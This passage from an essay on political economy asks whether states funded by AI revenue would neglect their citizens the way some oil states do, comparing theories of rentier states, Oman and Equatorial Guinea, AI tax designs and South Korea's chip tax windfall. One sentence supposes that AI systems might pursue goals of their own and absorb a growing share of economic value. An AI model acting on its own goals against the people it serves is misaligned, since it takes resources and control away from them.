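Karl argued that the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions, so oil exporters come to resemble one another unless they had already built a capable state. Centeno found that Latin American wars had not produced tax states, as European wars had, because governments could more easily borrow abroad or sell access to a commodity. Income from guano, bird droppings used as fertiliser, let Peru abolish a regressive tax in 1855, and by 1900 nitrate and iodine supplied about half of the Chilean government's revenue. This is good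 evidence that governments avoid taxing people when they can, but it doesn't show whether they then neglect those people.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Tilly on states' dependence on their citizens, Margaret Levi on taxpayers' voluntary compliance, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani on rentier states in the Arab world. Moore also relied on Tilly, but for the narrower point that rulers had to bargain with the owners of mobile capital. Kulveit and colleagues use him to support the broader claim that states became more inclusive because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers as well as taxes.

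On Moore's account, a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would still have taxpayers to bargain with, but those taxpayers would be the companies. Dorrell warns that such a government might answer to a narrower group of corporate interests.

Writers on AI also leave out most of Moore's doubts. Kulveit and colleagues state plainly that people participate less in politics when they pay no taxes, though the evidence on this is divided.

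### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Governments with similar rents can treat their people very differently, which is evidence against the idea that living on rents makes governments neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had natural resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had one autocratic ruler for decades.

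| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average for comparison | 32 (Middle East) | 89 (sub-Saharan Africa) |

In Oman, Sultan Qaboos expanded public services quickly. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's small entourage kept the oil wealth, and the state barely existed outside the security services.

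Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats against the rulers. They agree that an oil state gains little economically from spending on welfare, so they expect its rulers to keep the money unless something stops them. A credible threat of revolt can, because a welfare state then becomes worth its cost as a way to stay in power. When Qaboos took over in 1970, Oman was fighting a left-wing insurgency in its southern province of Dhofar.

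On this explanation, oil in both countries removed the first of Drago and Laine's two reasons for looking after people, but the second was enough to produce a welfare state in one of them. Drago and Laine give three replies. The incentive to neglect people remains, so the curse persists. A ruler who has bought off a revolt can return to repression later. And AI will make revolts much less likely to succeed, because states will be able to detect nearly every threat and use autonomous drones against the rest.

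The last reply matters most, because without it the threat of revolt could continue to protect people as it did in Oman. But that reply is a claim about surveillance and weapons, and whether it is true doesn't depend on where the government gets its money. The prediction that AI-funded states will abandon their people therefore requires two of the ties that Kulveit and colleagues describe to break, those through tax and the security forces.

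Oman is much weaker evidence against Moore because his claim was about accountability, and Omanis received hospitals and schools from a sultan they could not vote out.

Irwin and colleagues overlook this variation. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, a high-income country, and hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. Drago and Laine, who name the same three countries and Norway as rentier states, are more careful. They write that such states occasionally build large safety nets but in many cases leave most people very poor.

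The tax that Irwin and colleagues propose has other arguments in its favour, so the mistake does not undermine it. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a small unit of text or other data, and the government would add a percentage to the bill. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so that it would not discourage businesses from investing in AI. Each country would collect the tax on AI used within its borders, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

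It is less clear whether the tax would help with gradual disempowerment, one of their reasons for proposing it. They warn that states will lose interest in their citizens once most revenue comes from AI, but the tax would itself raise revenue from AI. It could pay for schools and pensions, but it would not give a government a reason to keep paying for them. Consumers would bear some of the tax through the price of AI services, but many might not notice it, as with other indirect taxes.

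### Voters and resistance

People do not have to pay tax to vote. Pensioners and unemployed people can vote now, and a government funded entirely by AI companies could still lose an election if it closed the schools. It could also tax those companies by law, so it would not have to rely on their goodwill. Formal power can also last without practical power behind it. For example, shareholders control factories they could not run or defend, because courts and police uphold their ownership. AI might even help voters if machines reliably followed the law and so left officials less room to ignore it.

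Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection. They think elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is, and other systems might carry out the laws. Anyone checking the results might need more AI to understand them.

Drago and Laine concede more to the objection. They think a stable democracy could override the incentives, and that democracy is probably necessary for breaking the curse. They doubt that weak democracies would manage it, and worry that courts and legislatures would be too slow to restrain a president or prime minister who used AI. They therefore recommend making courts and legislatures faster and reforming campaign finance and anti-corruption law.

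Some writers on AI support their hopes for strong democracies with Masi and Ricciuti's finding that oil did not harm countries that were already highly democratic. But those countries still needed their people as workers, officials and soldiers, so the finding cannot show what would happen to a democracy that did not need them.

A different criticism is that people would resist before this happened. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, economic power brings political influence, which brings more economic power, and hardly anyone organises against it. As examples of resistance, Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines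 in the 1830s. He thinks the skilled professionals threatened by AI may be better placed to organise. He also expects countries to diverge. For instance, the European Union's stronger social protection might soften the effects of job losses, while the Communist Party could control how quickly China adopts AI.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised opposition, and his point about differences between countries counts against their prediction that disempowerment would be global. But he does not show that the opposition would win, and he notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

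More recent protests have had some success. Dorrell describes how American dockworkers went on strike in 2024 and won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban on automation they wanted. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. Both groups had leverage because their employers still needed them. A strike by people whose work AI could already do would cost an employer very little, so workers who wanted to win lasting rules by striking would have to do so before AI could replace them.

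## Whether revenue from AI would free governments from their citizens

Citizens, like workers, can bargain only while someone needs what they supply. Whether AI would end a government's need for their taxes depends on how the government raised its money.

Moore judges whether a state's income is earned by how much organisational and political effort the state must make to raise it, especially among its own population. This effort usually goes together with citizens' cooperation, because a government that taxes millions of people needs both a large tax office and their compliance. But a government that taxes an AI company's profits might need very skilled officials and nothing from the public.

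| Revenue | Effort to collect it | Whose cooperation the state needs | What they could do instead of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage taxes | High | Employers and most working people | Work less, or off the books |
| Consumption taxes | High | Sellers, who keep records, and buyers | Trade for cash |
| Oil royalties | Low | A few companies | Delay new drilling, but the oil stays put |
| Profit taxes on a few AI firms | Few payers, but difficult audits | A few companies and their owners | Shift profits abroad, or build elsewhere |
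| Returns on publicly owned AI shares | Low once the state has the shares | The companies' managers | Reinvest the profits instead of paying dividends |

Moore himself rated oil revenue and broad taxes. The two AI rows extend his test to cases he did not consider.

Government income can be unearned even when it is collected as a tax. Moore counted oil money as rent whether it reached the government as royalties, taxes or the surplus of a state company. He did so because the resource was physically concentrated, a few linked organisations handled it from extraction to export with equipment that had few other uses, and it was easy to disrupt and so heavily guarded. A few companies running very large data centres would fit much of that description.

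Economists define rent more narrowly, as a return above what was needed to attract the investment. A tax on AI profits would fall largely on rent by that definition too. Korinek and Lockwood point out that corporate taxes let firms deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the normal return on capital. But they warn that high profits may reward investors for taking a large risk, and that tax officials find it hard to tell this reward apart from rent. A government that taxed AI too heavily could also end up with less AI, because someone has to keep paying for new chips and data centres, whereas oil is already in the ground.

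### A budget without wages

In an illustrative example, a government raises 100 units of revenue, with 75 from labour, 10 from company profits and 15 from elsewhere. AI then takes over much of the work, and labour revenue falls by 80 per cent, to 15 units. The government has to find another 60 units from AI firms or from taxes on what people buy.

| Source | Before AI | AI firms fill the gap | Consumption taxes fill the gap |
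|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 75 | 15 | 15 |
| Company profits | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| New consumption taxes | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Elsewhere | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If AI firms fill the gap, company profits supply 70 per cent of revenue. For comparison, Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplied about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. They suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold once a country's revenue looks more like that of the oil states than the OECD average. The revenue of the government in the example used to resemble the OECD average and now resembles that of the oil states.

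This is a crude measure because it leaves out how many companies pay. A government that collected 70 units from fifty thousand firms across every trade would have far more work to do, and far more payers to keep happy, than one that collected the same amount from three firms.

If consumption taxes fill the gap, the government still collects from nearly everyone. It has to register shops, check invoices and pursue people who trade for cash, and it wants people to have money to spend. The rates need not be extreme, since Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent could replace all present taxes in the United States. But the experiments in Uganda suggest that buyers might stop noticing such a tax.

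A consumption tax can raise net revenue only from people who spend money they did not get from the state. If a family lives on a state payment of 50 and pays 10 of it in consumption tax, the government records 10 in revenue, but the family still costs it 40. Once wages have shrunk, most of the people with money from other sources own capital.

Korinek and Lockwood prove a general result that points the same way. A constant consumption tax at rate τ has the same effect as a tax on wages, plus a single levy on the wealth people already hold, both at the rate

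τ / (1 + τ).

A 25 per cent consumption tax, for example, works like a 20 per cent tax on wages and existing wealth, because the government receives 25 of every 125 that a household spends. If there were no wages, only the tax on wealth would remain. The consumption tax would then, in effect, fall on the owners of capital, even though the whole population would seem to pay it.

In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, a government could keep raising the tax rate until differences in wealth hardly mattered and everyone consumed what an equal payment from the state allowed. This would produce near-perfect equality, but everyone would live on money from the government. Korinek and Lockwood treat it as a theoretical limit, since evasion and administrative costs would stop a real government well short of it.

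### When people no longer do most of the consuming

Consumption taxes raise enough revenue only while people consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood call this period the first stage of the change. In their second stage, AI systems produce most of the value and also absorb a growing share of it. This could happen if a few owners had everything they wanted and reinvested their profits in AI, or if AI systems pursued goals of their own. A tax on household spending would raise little from a company that uses its earnings to build more data centres.

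The government would then have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree. An AI system owns capital K, which becomes AK after a year. The system spends part of this on its own goals and keeps a share γ. If the government takes a fraction τ of what is left, people consume τγAK, and the system starts the next year with (1 − τ)γAK. Taking more now leaves less to tax later. On a simple assumption about how people value consumption, the best rate is

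τ = 1 − β,

where β is the weight people give to next year's welfare compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the government should take 4 per cent a year. So if 100 units of capital have become 120 after the system's own spending, people get 4.8 and the rest goes on growing. On this assumption the best rate does not depend on how productive the AI is.

This model assumes that the government wants to maximise people's welfare and can make the AI's owners pay. Those assumptions are reasonable for working out an ideal tax, but Moore's theory is about why a government would want to serve its people. In the second stage, people supply neither work nor spending worth taxing, so the government has no fiscal reason to listen to the public. Whether the government could make the owners pay would depend on how easily they could leave.

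### AI firms in the citizens' place

There is good reason to expect AI revenue to behave like oil revenue, since few companies would pay it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect ownership of AI to be even more concentrated than ownership of other capital, because a leading model is expensive to train and a firm can then run it on as many machines as it can get. A government that relied on a few such firms would probably guard them as oil states guard their fields.

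A government that relied on revenue from AI firms might also want to keep those firms few. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to be for its profits to fund public payments worth 11 per cent of American output. If the government captured about 15 per cent of those profits, AI would have to be roughly five to seven times as productive as today's automation at the tasks it takes over. If the government captured 33 per cent, about 3.2 times would be enough. A concentrated market lowers the threshold further, because firms with little competition have larger profits to tax. Nayebi does not recommend monopoly and warns of the harm it can do, but a government that depended on these profits would have a reason to protect the firms from competitors, at their customers' expense.

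The main difference from oil is that AI firms may be able to move. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as intangible and mobile, and warn that even a tax on data centres' electricity or water might lead companies to look for a country that taxes them less. An AI company is therefore more like the London merchant who could leave for Amsterdam than like an oilfield. A government that needed the company's money would have to offer something in return, so the bargain Moore described could survive with AI firms in place of citizens.

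How much leverage this gave companies would depend on what they had already built. A company can book its profits in another country, or put its next data centre there, but it cannot easily move one that is already running. Firms with a lot of money tied up in one place have more reason to influence its government. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that the concentration of capital and heavy investment in fixed assets have increased technology firms' interest in regulatory capture, which means getting regulators to serve the industry they oversee. AI taxes could add to this danger. Faivre and Cen want them to help pay for the oversight of AI, which would give regulators a steady income but would also make that income rise as the industry grew.

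Citizens might still gain from a bargain between the government and a few firms. Moore thought even self-interested bargaining by business could be good for countries where the state bargained with nobody. His example was a group of large companies in Karachi that threatened a tax strike unless Pakistan's government dealt with crime in the city. Safer streets would have helped everyone who lived there. AI firms would also want reliable courts and a steady electricity supply. But companies that no longer employed many people would have little reason to ask for schools or hospitals.

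If a government's revenue came from a few AI companies, each could make its own deal with the government and might settle for private favours. Moore noted that this happened in post-communist Russia, where the owners of the largest enterprises lent to the government through a rigged market in short-term debt.

Moore observed that scholars of rich countries look to either voters or mobile capital to restrain government, and increasingly see the two as opposed. In early modern Britain, the relationship between government and taxpayers largely provided both restraints, because the people who could move their capital were also well represented in Parliament. If a government drew most of its money from AI firms, the voters who elected it would not be its main source of revenue.

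Many countries could not strike even this bargain, because foreigners would own the AI their people used. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within such a country would be the same whether the gains went to foreign owners or to an autonomous AI. The country's government would have few AI profits to tax at home and would probably have to tax the use of AI instead.

### Public funds and dividends

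A government could get revenue from AI without bargaining over taxes if it owned part of the AI companies. Several American proposals would move toward this. According to Faivre and Cen, Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would start a public fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed an American Equity Fund to share the gains from owning AI capital. Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as a form of insurance, because their value would probably rise when wage tax revenue collapsed.

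Nayebi cites Singapore and Abu Dhabi as models of how governments can profit from AI through ownership. Owning shares is a sound way to raise money, but the returns would be among the least "earned" income, in Moore's sense, that a state could have. Abu Dhabi is a hereditary monarchy, so a state can evidently manage a large public fund without answering to voters.

Rules about how a government may use the fund are a limited safeguard. Moore judged that putting oil revenue into dedicated funds with restricted access, as Norway does, did not seriously constrain any government, least of all an undemocratic one.

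Paying the returns to citizens as a dividend might make them watch the fund more closely. The experiment from the Chr. Michelsen Institute gives some reason for doubt, because participants demanded more accountability when they had both earned the money and held it before the government took it. Citizens would not have earned the dividend, although they would have held it if the government paid it out and then taxed part of it back.

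Martin's theory of loss aversion is more encouraging. Someone who is used to a dividend of 1,000 a month may resent losing 200 of it to tax, whether or not she earned it. But a government that wanted to avoid her resentment could pay her 800 instead, at the same cost. A tax may also be unnecessary, since players in the games in Ghana and Uganda were as demanding about oil and aid money as about taxes. None of these experiments involved a regular public dividend, so they are only a rough guide.

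Even if dividends led people to demand more of their government, the dividends would not give them anything to withhold. The residents of Kananga could refuse to pay the property tax, but a government that taxed a dividend could deduct the tax before sending the money.

Citizens would have more leverage if they owned the shares themselves. Growiec and colleagues compare universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, with universal basic capital, under which everyone owns some of the machines or companies. They expect either one to bring a lasting reduction in inequality, as long as taxes on capital fund the basic income. Ownership looks better for accountability, because people who could sell their shares or hold them abroad would be a little like Moore's merchants, and the government would have to persuade many of them to pay taxes. This would last only as long as the law protected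 their holdings and most people kept their shares.

### What governments get from AI now

No government yet gets most of its revenue from AI. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits still make up about half of national income, so nothing like the 80 per cent fall in the example has happened.

The companies that make the best-known AI models are not yet a promising source of profit tax. OpenAI, for example, has run at a large loss, and a company that loses money owes little or no profit tax, though its employees pay income tax.

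Governments receive much more money from the companies that supply the AI industry. The South Korean firms Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make memory chips, which AI data centres use in large quantities. Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026) gives an estimate that their combined operating profit would rise from 91 trillion won in 2025 to 638 trillion in 2026. The finance ministry expected corporate tax to bring in 136.4 trillion won, or 28.5 per cent of national tax revenue.

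Park (2026), in *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*, reports that the ministry forecasts 216.7 trillion won from corporate tax and 180 trillion from income tax in 2027. Corporate tax has not exceeded income tax since 2012. Jun (2026), in *Korea set to draw up 'super budget' of over $578 bil*, put expected tax revenue for 2027 at more than 600 trillion won if the boom continued. Corporate tax would then be about 36 per cent of the total at most.

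South Korea, which Moore counted among the tax states, would then exceed Norway's 30 per cent. But these figures overstate its dependence on AI, because they include the taxes that all other companies pay and because the chipmakers also sell to makers of phones and computers. The figures are also shares of tax revenue alone, and taxes made up less than two thirds of the government's total revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's national tax revenue rises through September* (2026).

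The two chipmakers paid 11.2 trillion won in corporate tax in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026). This was small compared with their operating profits of almost 245 trillion won in the same period, based on figures in Jun's *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* (2026), so larger payments were probably still to come.

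Part of the windfall also comes from taxes on workers' pay, since chipmakers still need engineers. Xinhua reported that tax revenue from January to September was 95.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier. Corporate tax supplied 51.9 trillion of the increase and income tax 15.7 trillion, partly because bonuses were larger.

Chip revenue does resemble oil revenue in its volatility. Park reports that South Korea's corporate tax receipts fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024, while income tax receipts were much steadier. The government therefore proposed a Future Fund of 162.3 trillion won to save unexpected revenue in good years and spend it in bad ones. Lee Tae-suk of the Korea Development Institute warned that the fund could give policymakers too much discretion over the money.

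The main opposition party wanted to repay government debt instead. It did not succeed, but the parties agreed that the government could change only 20 per cent of the fund's spending without parliament's approval, down from 30 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). Both parties must stand for election again, although most voters paid little of the windfall themselves.
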